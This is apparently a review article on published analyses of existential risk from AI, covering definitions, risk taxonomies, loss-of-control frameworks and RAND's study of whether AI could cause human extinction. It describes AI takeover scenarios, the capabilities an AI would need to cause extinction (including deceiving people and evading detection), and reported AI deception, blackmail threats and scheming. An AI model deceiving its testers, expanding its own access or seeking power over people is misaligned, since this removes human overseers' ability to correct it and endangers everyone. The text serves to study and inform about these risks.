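# Public analyses of existential risk from AI: who has made them, how they work and what they conclude

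## What is being analysed, and who publishes the analyses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, will kill every human being or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. Philosophers took up the subject early, and research institutes, forecasters, AI companies and governments have since published analyses too. The analyses include lists of ways things could go wrong, diagrams with a probability on every branch, surveys of experts, fictional histories of the next few years and role-playing exercises for officials.

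All of these analyses concern an event that has never happened, so analysts have no past cases to count. Their results therefore depend heavily on what they ask and how they word it. Several of the most common terms have different meanings, though they sound interchangeable.

### What the terms cover

In *Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an existential risk as one that threatens to bring an early end to intelligent life that began on Earth, or to permanently and drastically damage what that life could have become. In human terms, an existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is narrower because it covers only the death of every human.

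Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the definition should cover more than extinction. A nuclear war or pandemic could leave a few survivors at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime could use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. Humanity survives in all three cases, but each could be about as bad as early extinction. Greaves suggests using early extinction as the benchmark and counting anything close to it in badness as an existential catastrophe. She also notes that human extinction need not be a disaster from an impartial standpoint if equally intelligent and sentient successors took over. The definition above sets that case aside and counts the death of every human as an existential catastrophe.

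Existential catastrophe is hard to measure because the loss has to be permanent. If AI helped a dictatorship seize the whole world, an observer a year later could not know whether the regime would last, and so could not know whether an existential catastrophe had taken place. Greaves therefore prefers definitions based on how much value people should expect to lose, judged at the time, over definitions that depend on the final outcome. Forecasters face a similar difficulty, since nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction.

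Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to steer their own future. The preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes it from extinction and from the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Disempowered people might be healthy and rich, and the process need not start with a disaster. Institutions could hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer realistically take them back. Delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people who can still replace the system or revise the arrangement have kept their power. An AI takeover is a more specific event, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will.

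Loss of control has no settled definition, and some definitions are much broader than others. In its plain sense, it means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses similar wording and does not require the loss to last. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, requiring that the systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition in a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and, read literally, covers any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions.

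Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected these definitions and found no consensus. They then placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales, how severe the harm was and how hard it was to interrupt, and proposed three degrees:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
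- **Strict loss of control:** maximally severe and permanent events, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of scope because its nature is uncertain. Their scheme therefore has no obvious place for a permanent loss of control that leaves everyone alive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for this outcome, in which people cannot regain control and humanity is lastingly marginalised but does not go extinct.

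The terms so far mostly describe outcomes, but misalignment and misuse are causes. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback on AI systems' answers made the systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not improve their accuracy.

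In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and the system may work exactly as its makers intended. Structural risks are a looser group, in which competition, bad organisation or the interaction of many actors causes the harm.

Causes do not correspond one-to-one with outcomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that writers usually discuss loss of control together with misalignment, though people could lose control in other ways. Somebody could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, which would be misuse. Plenty of misalignment is also trivial. The chatbot that told a user it could blackmail him was misaligned but did not cause a catastrophe.

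Many estimates are conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence being built. AGI is AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all of it. Definitions of AGI vary by author, so two people who estimate the risk "once AGI exists" may mean different kinds of AI.

### Why an estimate of one outcome says little about another

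In an invented example, there are 100 equally likely futures. In 89 of them, nothing terrible happens. In ten, people lose control of powerful AI systems. They regain it at great cost in four of these, never regain it but survive in five, and all die in one. In the remaining future, a terrorist group uses an obedient AI system to build a weapon that kills everyone.

Someone who holds exactly these beliefs should give all of the following answers:

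| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will people lose control of AI, even temporarily? | 10% |
| Will they lose it for good? | 6% |
| Will humanity survive but be permanently disempowered? | 5% |
| Will there be an existential catastrophe involving AI? | 7% |
| Will AI lead to human extinction? | 2% |
| Will loss of control of AI lead to human extinction? | 1% |

Two people can agree about everything and still give estimates of 10% and 2%, because they are estimating different things. Two analysts who both say 5% may also be talking about different events, and one may mean "by 2100" while the other means "if anyone builds superintelligence".

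### What the studies ask

Studies that share a definition may still answer different questions. Some authors ask what could happen at all, and catalogue pathways from an initial failure or attack to a catastrophe. The length of a catalogue is not evidence that any pathway in it is likely. Sienicki and Sienicki say this about their own framework. They give no numerical probability of extinction, and they insist that evidence for one link in a chain does not support the rest.

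Whether extinction is physically possible is a separate question, with a stricter test than the catalogues usually apply. People live all over the planet in very different conditions, and many would adapt. A financial collapse, a regional war or a failure of communications could be dreadful without coming near to killing everyone. An analyst who wants to show that extinction is possible has to explain why people would fail to intervene, adapt and survive. Even if that explanation is sound, it doesn't establish whether anyone or anything will cause extinction.

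Probability is the business of three further kinds of work: philosophical arguments that divide the risk into steps, engineering models, and forecasts by experts or by people with a good record of prediction. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe risk modelling as two jobs, mapping the causal routes from hazard to harm and then estimating how likely and how severe each route is. They judge that writing on catastrophic AI risk has become good at the first job and remains mostly qualitative on the second. Their review draws on:

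- the safety engineering of nuclear plants and aircraft
- analysis of catastrophic AI risks
- methods for putting numbers on cyberattacks
- Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables whose probabilities depend on one another
- the study of thresholds that nobody should be allowed to cross

Jackson and colleagues conclude that no single one of these traditions is sufficient.

Other authors study how events might unfold. They write scenarios, which describe possible sequences of events, or run games in which players act out an AI race between companies and states. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, say that scenario methods help planners prepare for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely. A vivid scenario can reveal a decision that nobody had thought about, but its vividness should not make anyone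 think it more probable.

Finally, some analyses examine how institutions would respond to a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on exercises in which officials and analysts advise a fictional US president during an emergency involving AI. The organisers wrote the emergency into the game, so the exercises are not evidence that such an emergency is likely, but they are useful evidence of what the players wanted to know and found they lacked.

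Developers and governments also test existing AI systems for relevant abilities and behaviour. These tests bear on several of these questions because they show which steps in a proposed pathway current systems can already carry out.

### The main bodies and scholars

The field is small. RAND, the American policy research organisation, works on several of these questions, while most of the other organisations specialise. RAND has reported on 26 further games it ran between June 2025 and February 2026. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at the University of Oxford, is the only organisation in the table that no longer exists. It opened in 2005 and closed on 16 April 2024.

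| Body or scholar | Main method | Public output |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Feasibility study; crisis exercises | Free reports, including Smith and colleagues |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting tournaments; expert panels | Reports on forecasts and their accuracy |
| AI Futures Project | Written scenario; tabletop exercise | The *AI 2027* website and supporting forecasts |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Role-play simulation of an AI race | Papers on the game *Intelligence Rising* |
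| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Risk and decision analysis | Papers, including a fault-tree model of AI catastrophe |
| SaferAI | Quantitative risk models | Papers, including work with Jackson and colleagues |
| Apollo Research | Tests of AI models; analysis of loss of control | Test results; taxonomy by Stix and colleagues |
| Centre for Future Generations, Brussels | Written scenarios | Scenarios of advanced AI for European policymakers |
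| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Conceptual argument; policy research | Papers and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Conceptual research on conflict involving AI | Research agenda and papers |
| Future of Humanity Institute (2005–2024) | Philosophical analysis; early game design | Books and papers, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
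| Joe Carlsmith | Argument in steps, with probabilities | Report on power-seeking AI |
| Andrew Critch | Catalogue of pathways | Taxonomy of societal-scale risks, with Stuart Russell |
| Seth Baum | Risk analysis; fault trees | Papers, many through the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute |

These authors know one another's work well and often know one another personally. Researchers from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes devised the first version of *Intelligence Rising* together in 2017. According to its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project has a researcher who used to work at MIRI and a chief operating officer who co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Carlsmith reviewed its scenario. Agreement among several of these bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, though shared backgrounds don't make anyone wrong.

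### Who pays

RAND discloses the most about its funding. Smith and colleagues state that RAND initiated the research itself and paid for it from operating income and gifts, and they name eight of the donors: Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. RAND's notice for the later 26 games lists the same donors except Tallinn, with Open Philanthropy appearing as Coefficient Giving, the name it adopted in November 2025. Both notices give the donors as examples, so Tallinn's absence does not prove that he stopped giving.

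In both, RAND says that its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". It also describes safeguards, including staff training, screening of projects for conflicts of interest, mandatory disclosure and peer review. The peer reviewers that Smith and colleagues acknowledge also worked at RAND. The assurance covers what researchers conclude, but not which subjects a centre has the money to study, and donors who care about AI risk can influence that simply by giving.

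It is harder to tell from the other bodies' disclosures how far the same donors support them. The AI Futures Project invites donations on its page about itself but names no donors there. One publicly known link is that Tallinn, a RAND donor and Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which is also in the table. This does not show that a single group of funders pays for the field.

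### What outsiders can inspect

Nearly all of these reports are free to read. Anyone can put different probabilities into a published step-by-step argument and see how the result changes. The same is true of an engineering model if its builders release the structure and inputs, although Jackson and colleagues list the right level of transparency among the field's open questions.

Forecasts can be checked more strictly, but only once the outcome is known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, examines the 38 of 172 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament that now have known answers. The forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 will stay untested for a long time. The AI Futures Project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error in its work.

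Games are much less open. RAND's notetakers write down what players say, and RAND then publishes a summary. Smith and colleagues report how many senior officials, staff and analysts attended each session they describe, and which departments the organisers invited, but they don't identify the players or quote any of them at length. There is even less public evidence for *Intelligence Rising*. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games, for which facilitators completed 17 internal record forms. Their account otherwise depends heavily on the memories of three facilitators, who also helped to design the game and write the paper, and who acknowledge that this may bias it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues classify the groups that played by type, such as AI company, university course or think tank.

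This report cannot cover classified government analyses. RAND invited members of the US intelligence community, among others, to its exercises, but the intelligence assessment given to the players was fictional, so the published results do not show what any agency has concluded in private.

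## Catalogues of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe

A catalogue, or taxonomy, sorts possible catastrophes into classes and usually includes a story showing how each could happen. Catalogues are often written for sceptical readers who have heard that AI might kill everyone and want to know how. They can also help researchers notice routes to catastrophe that they have overlooked.

### How a taxonomy is built

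An author has to decide what to sort by. The classes might depend on who acts, whether anyone means harm, how quickly events unfold or what mechanism does the damage. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviewed earlier overviews and judged their choice of categories fairly subjective. Chin proposes describing each risk by seven properties:

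- **Intent:** whether anyone means to cause harm.
- **Competency:** whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do.
- **Entity:** whether the danger comes from humans, AI or both.
- **Polarity:** whether one AI agent causes the harm or several do by interacting.
- **Linearity:** whether the harm follows a direct chain or grows through feedback and cascading failures.
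- **Reach:** whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others.
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a knock-on effect, such as political instability after mass unemployment.

Chin classes an AI-assisted attack with weapons of mass destruction as intentional, human and linear, and says its harm stays with those involved. Chin's categories are well defined, but this last classification is open to argument, because most victims of such an attack would be bystanders.

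A taxonomy can cover every case if its classes come from questions whose answers leave nothing out. For example, every disaster either involved an intent to kill or did not. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, took this method from fault trees, the diagrams safety engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes. They also warn that full coverage is of little use by itself. Sorting disasters by whether they fall on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but teach us nothing. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests ways to reduce them.

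In a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) suggested dropping the familiar distinction between misuse and misalignment. He observed that his fellow speakers disagreed about how many types of AI risk there are but all accepted at least these two.

### Sorting by intent and by accountability

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort "omnicide", meaning events that kill all or almost all humans, into five classes. One class is for events with no intent to kill behind them. The other four are for events where that intent belonged to a state, another human institution, individuals or an AI system. They tell one story for each class.

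| Class | Story |
|---|---|
| Unintentional | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate work and politics. Farmland gives way to infrastructure for machines, and most people starve. |
| Intentional, by states | Rival countries give drone fleets fixed rules for retaliation. Small border violations escalate automatically into a global war. |
| Intentional, by institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One company, in desperation, releases a disease for which it alone has a vaccine. |
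| Intentional, by individuals | People who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in simulated worlds, with AI assistants, and then carry it out. |
| Intentional, by AI | Two AI systems seize power, build an economy that doesn't need people, and use the survivors as raw material. |

Some events fit more than one class, so Critch and Tsimerman assign each to the first class that matches. They also count an event as intentional if the killers wanted only some people dead but nearly everyone died. Classifying an event still requires judgement. For example, in their story of an unintentional event, machines kill violent protesters, apparently on purpose, but most people die from hunger and other side effects of the machine economy.

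The classes cover every omnicide, but Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge that they leave out infertility and falling birth rates, which could end humanity without anyone being killed. They also leave out futures in which people survive without power.

Critch's earlier taxonomy with Russell covers any harm to a whole society, fatal or not, and sorts it by who is accountable. It has six types:

1. **Diffusion of responsibility:** no single group is accountable for the technology.
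2. **Bigger than expected:** the creators did not expect a major effect on society, as when a prototype leaks from a laboratory.
3. **Worse than expected:** the creators expected a major effect but no substantial risk.
4. **Wilful indifference:** the creators foresaw harm as a side effect and went ahead.
5. **Criminal weaponisation:** creators outside government intended harm.
6. **State weaponisation:** a state intended harm.

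The first type has a small precedent in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage. In Critch and Russell's story of a "production web", they cannot. Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, and the automated companies increasingly trade with one another. Eventually they can supply all their own needs. They then deplete farmland, water and other things people need, but people depend on them too heavily to agree on when and how to shut them down.

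The two taxonomies can classify the same disaster differently. If an AI system decided to kill everyone, Critch and Tsimerman would put the event in the AI class. The earlier taxonomy would class it as worse than expected if the system's makers had thought it safe, and as wilful indifference if they had known of the danger. The earlier taxonomy is therefore more useful for deciding whom to regulate, while the later one shows more directly where a decision to kill could come from.

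### Sudden takeover and slow erosion

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or its prospects, from "accumulative" risks, in which smaller harms build up.

The standard decisive story begins when developers give a superintelligent system a goal. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls more resources. People might switch the system off, and they hold resources it could use, so it removes them. In Bostrom's thought experiment, the goal is merely to make as many paperclips as possible. The story relies on the claims that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal and that very different goals lead to similar intermediate aims. It also requires a system powerful enough to overcome human resistance.

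An accumulative catastrophe does not require such a system. In Kasirzadeh's account, it begins with harms that people usually regard as social or ethical problems, including manipulation, insecurity, mass surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. These harms interact and weaken institutions, markets and public trust. Eventually, a shock that society could once have absorbed sets off failures that spread from one system to another, and civilisation collapses beyond recovery.

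In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that his worries about extinction were different from the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru. If Kasirzadeh's accumulative view is right, problems of the kind Gebru studies could be early stages of the catastrophe Hinton fears, and the familiar dispute over which to prioritise is partly mistaken.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another slow route to catastrophe, which requires neither a power-seeking AI system nor a final shock. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Workers spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers and officials. People also steer these systems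 deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, including management and other decisions.
2. Companies and institutions that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't.
3. People lose wages and bargaining power, and a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.
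4. Companies that profit from automation use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which speeds up the change.
5. People can no longer direct the systems on which they depend.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may remain rich, perhaps on a basic income, while AI systems make more of the decisions and control more of the economy over time. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The economy could be growing quickly in either case, so people might get no warning from the usual statistics.

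The main objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the process down. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition, given how societies have treated earlier technologies. People may also react to what they expect AI to do. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if it leads enough customers to withdraw their money. Fear of AI could likewise produce political movements, and conflict between them, well before the feared event. Jedlička expects the path to branch, reverse or jump, but he doesn't conclude that the future is safe, since such conflict could itself be highly disruptive.

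Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They accept that people might try to protect their economic position through politics or culture, but they expect economic pressure to weaken those defences too. Their stronger reply is that even brutal regimes of the past needed human workers and soldiers, which limited how badly they could treat people without collapsing. If human labour were no longer needed, people would lose that leverage, and strikes would have little force.

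That reply explains how resistance could fail late in the process better than how it could fail early, when governments and employers still depend on people and Jedlička's opposition would have most force. The two sides therefore disagree largely about timing, and neither offers a measurement that would show whether people will organise before they lose their leverage.

### Catastrophes caused by human decisions

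*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024), a review from the Center on Long-Term Risk, collects and rates existing scenarios; the Center commissioned no new forecasts for it. The review covers catastrophes caused by people's choices while AI systems broadly do as their operators wish. "Misuse" here means much more than deliberate harm. The Center's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) explicitly includes reckless deployment without adequate safeguards, and the full review includes social breakdown that nobody intended.

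Martin sorts the scenarios by outcome. Human extinction counts as war if it results from a war driven by AI, and as decay if it happens because AI has spread weapons or made civilisation fragile. If humans survive under a permanent social order, the classification depends on whether that order is plainly dystopian.

| Category | Example | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | An arms race ends in a very short and exceptionally destructive war | Moderate | High |
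| Totalitarianism | Emergency surveillance against dangerous uses of AI becomes permanent | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay | Cheap, powerful weapons spread to small groups and cannot be recalled | High | Moderate to low |
| Non-anthropocentric disaster | The future looks acceptable but contains vast suffering among animals or conscious AI systems | Unclear | Unclear |

Martin considers war the greatest threat. Wars have precedents, and it is fairly easy to trace how AI could make one more likely or more destructive. Decay is more plausible, but most of its harms are diffuse, and Martin finds no clear path from them to an existential catastrophe unless dangerous weapons spread. That judgement counts against Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, in which diffuse harms make the final collapse possible.

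Martin scored each scenario for likelihood and for its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and describes the scores as initial intuition rather than the result of rigorous analysis. The scores depend on the assumptions that AI advances over years and that systems stay obedient enough for human choices to remain the main danger.

The review also shows how a remedy for one danger can increase another. Close surveillance might stop a terrorist group from using AI to build a weapon, but it could also help a government make its rule permanent. Martin concludes that no single strategy would be enough.

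Martin built the categories partly from a survey by Clarke and colleagues, who in August 2020 asked researchers in AI safety and governance which scenarios they found likeliest. Clarke and colleagues contacted 135 people and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already occurred and to divide the probability among five explanations and an "other" option:

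- A single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many systems learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically.
- Systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence.
- Developments in AI cause or worsen a war.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

No explanation stood out, with medians between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other". Individual answers varied widely, and at least one person gave 70% or more to each option. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

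The high figure for "other" suggested that the list was incomplete, and Martin used respondents' descriptions of those other scenarios to add totalitarianism and to widen misuse into decay. The survey does not show how likely any of the scenarios is, because someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe could give the scenarios the same relative weights as someone who thinks the chance is 50%. The answers are also six years old and come from people who had chosen to work on AI risk.

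### Degrees of lost control, and maps of the route there

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts outcomes by how bad they are. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and used 12 scenarios from them to define three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. An outcome is a deviation if it causes less economic damage than the threshold the US government uses to identify events of national importance, whereas bounded loss of control could seriously affect national security.

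Legislators can use these degrees to specify which events a law covers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* found that existing writing on loss of control does not clearly match either the mildest degree or the most extreme, so a law that uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it could be read to mean either.

Apollo Research adds the idea of a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has, or could obtain, enough ability, access and permission for a single trigger to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. This state can exist before any harm has happened. People might create it by giving capable systems wide powers in important settings, or a system might expand its own access. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Apollo Research considers permanent safety highly implausible in such a state, because no complex technology has ever been free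 of unknown faults. It recommends avoiding or delaying the state, and keeping several layers of safeguards if it occurs.

But however long exposure to a risk lasts, the total chance of disaster can stay well below 100% if safeguards reduce the yearly chance quickly enough. Apollo Research allows for this by predicting an eventual loss of control only if countermeasures fail.

Causal pathway maps show the steps from an initial cause to the final harm. Chin begins each map with a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a weapon of mass destruction, the hazard is an AI model with knowledge that could help an attacker, the event is the weapon's release and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin then draws a flowchart of the steps and conditions in between. The flowchart shows where someone could intervene, for example by restricting who can use the model.

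Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) applies the method to AI companies' use of AI to automate their own research, tracing routes from there to a loss of control. Because this automation is already under way, researchers can look for evidence of the early steps now. Later steps may still be impossible, and RAND's feasibility study examines that question for extinction.

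### Existential outcomes with and without a catastrophe

Many maps run through a visible disaster, but some existential outcomes might not involve one. In their October 2026 paper, Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two cases with a short formula:

*P*(existential outcome) = *p*<sub>cat</sub> × (1 − *Q*<sub>cat</sub>) + *P*(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here *p*<sub>cat</sub> is the probability that AI contributes to a civilisation-scale catastrophe. *Q*<sub>cat</sub> is the probability that, given such a catastrophe, humanity avoids all three of the outcomes that Sienicki and Sienicki call existential: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The first term therefore covers catastrophes that end in at least one of these outcomes. The second term covers cases in which at least one of them occurs without such a catastrophe.

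Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 8% chance of a catastrophe and that humanity would then have a 75% chance of avoiding all three outcomes. The first term is 8% × 25%, or 2%. If the chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe is 3%, the total is 5%. An analyst who studied only catastrophes would report 2% and miss more than half of the risk.

The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any numbers and isn't evidence for them. It also holds if the causes affect one another. For instance, a catastrophe could speed up disempowerment, and growing dependence on AI could make a catastrophe harder to stop. An analyst can't find *Q*<sub>cat</sub> by multiplying the chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment, because those chances may depend on one another.

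Sorting the scenarios in the other catalogues by the formula's terms shows what each catalogue leaves out. All five of Critch and Tsimerman's stories belong in the first term, since each involves mass death. Kasirzadeh's accumulative route also belongs there because, despite its slow start, it ends in a collapse. Relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, belongs in the second term. A permanent human dictatorship like the one Martin describes is harder to place, because some humans would still be in charge, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't say how influence must be shared for humanity to count as having kept it.

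Comparing catalogues in this way can reveal that an estimate has left something out, but it cannot show how large the missing part is.

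## Could AI physically kill everyone? RAND's feasibility study

Most catalogues assume that a bad enough disaster could kill everyone. The RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested that assumption in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. They supposed that an AI system was trying to kill every human being, without examining whether any system would, and asked whether it could succeed.

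Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. *Extinction of the human species* points out that even a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone would cause extinction only if the survivors could not support themselves or have children. The RAND team therefore did not count the collapse of civilisation as a success for the attacker.

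One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easier to defend, because a scenario that only might work would not refute it.

### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering

The team chose three threats that people commonly regard as existential. For nuclear weapons, they considered three ways AI could bring about a launch:

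- A government could deliberately give AI a part in nuclear decisions.
- AI could deceive the people with authority to launch, through propaganda or falsified technical data.
- AI could gain unauthorised control of the weapons.

According to *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, the RAND team concluded that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", but that this could change if governments bring AI into the decision chain or AI gains unauthorised access.

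Even if every nuclear warhead were launched, some people would probably survive. Nine countries hold over 12,000 warheads, but people are too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. Vermeer writes that the resulting fires could not produce as much ash as the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

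Other experts rate nuclear war as more dangerous than RAND does. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health gives both nuclear war and malicious use of AI "extinction potential" this century, while calling the likelihood of each low, as Common Dreams reports in *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The commission counts 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, which are evidence about how likely a nuclear war is. It also argues that famine after a nuclear war would affect every region, including those far from the fighting. This bears more directly on RAND's conclusion, but such a famine could still leave survivors in every region.

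The team found pathogens harder to assess. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors out of 8.3 billion people, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994%. Vermeer still thinks that someone could probably design pathogens that come close to 100% lethality, and that AI could help spread the pathogens quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so the attacker would have to find and kill them some other way. The team could not determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out.

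Designing a pathogen is also only part of the work. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares the rest to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece can ruin the whole model. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies, in effect, that a much more capable system could trick a human into doing the laboratory work. But anyone it tricked would still face the technical difficulties Xing describes.

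Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate. The team concluded that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to places that remained habitable, if necessary near the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and some of them stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic the world produces every year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

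This case came closest to refuting the hypothesis. In passages that The Sociable quotes in *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (the study was an analysis, not a wargame), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon call geoengineering "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but add that it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing it. AI may therefore not matter much in the case that best establishes that extinction is physically possible. A group of people determined enough to make the gases would pose the same threat.

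The three cases leave the hypothesis undecided, but not everyone has reported them that way. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) acknowledges that the RAND team could not rule out extinction threats, then adds that the team thought it probably should rule them out. That fits the nuclear case, but not what the team wrote about the other two.

### Four things an AI would need

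From the three cases, the team listed four capabilities that an AI would need to cause extinction. They hold that an attempt would fail if any one were missing. Each capability also gives governments and developers something to watch for.

| Capability | Why an attempt would fail without it | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | None of the three attacks could happen by accident | A system pursues destructive goals, whether or not a person supplied them |
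| Control of key physical systems | Software by itself cannot launch a missile or make a chemical | AI gains authority over weapons, laboratories or large factories |
| The ability to persuade people and avoid detection | The AI would need human help, and people who discovered the plan could stop it | Systems deceive their testers or manipulate their users |
| The ability to survive without human maintainers | Power and computing would fail as people died, with survivors still to be found | Robots can run and repair power stations and data centres unaided |

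The fourth capability is the hardest to reconcile with current technology. AI systems today run on equipment that people power, cool and repair. A system that killed most of them would probably disable itself and so be unable to kill the survivors.

But the geoengineering case may not require the AI to survive without human maintainers. The Sociable lists only three minimum capabilities for that case: wanting extinction, organising large-scale production and concealing it. Leaving out the fourth makes sense, because gases that last for centuries would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped working. The claim that an attempt needs all four capabilities is therefore better supported for pathogens, where the attacker would have to pursue survivors, than for geoengineering.

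People could also supply some of what the AI lacks. According to the Associated Press story, humans still oversee and carry out the attack in RAND's pathogen scenario. If a group of people used an obedient AI system to try to kill everyone, the system would not need an objective of its own. Monitoring only for AI systems with hostile goals would miss that group.

Some early signs are already visible. Vermeer says developers are trying to build more autonomous systems and have observed AI that can scheme and deceive. He considers it plausible that someone could create a system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. Another RAND paper says a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control, though it says the benefits of robots are likely to outweigh the risks in most settings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that within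 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet, according to the Associated Press. That might give attackers access to electricity grids and water systems, but keeping a grid running for years without engineers is much harder than breaking into it.

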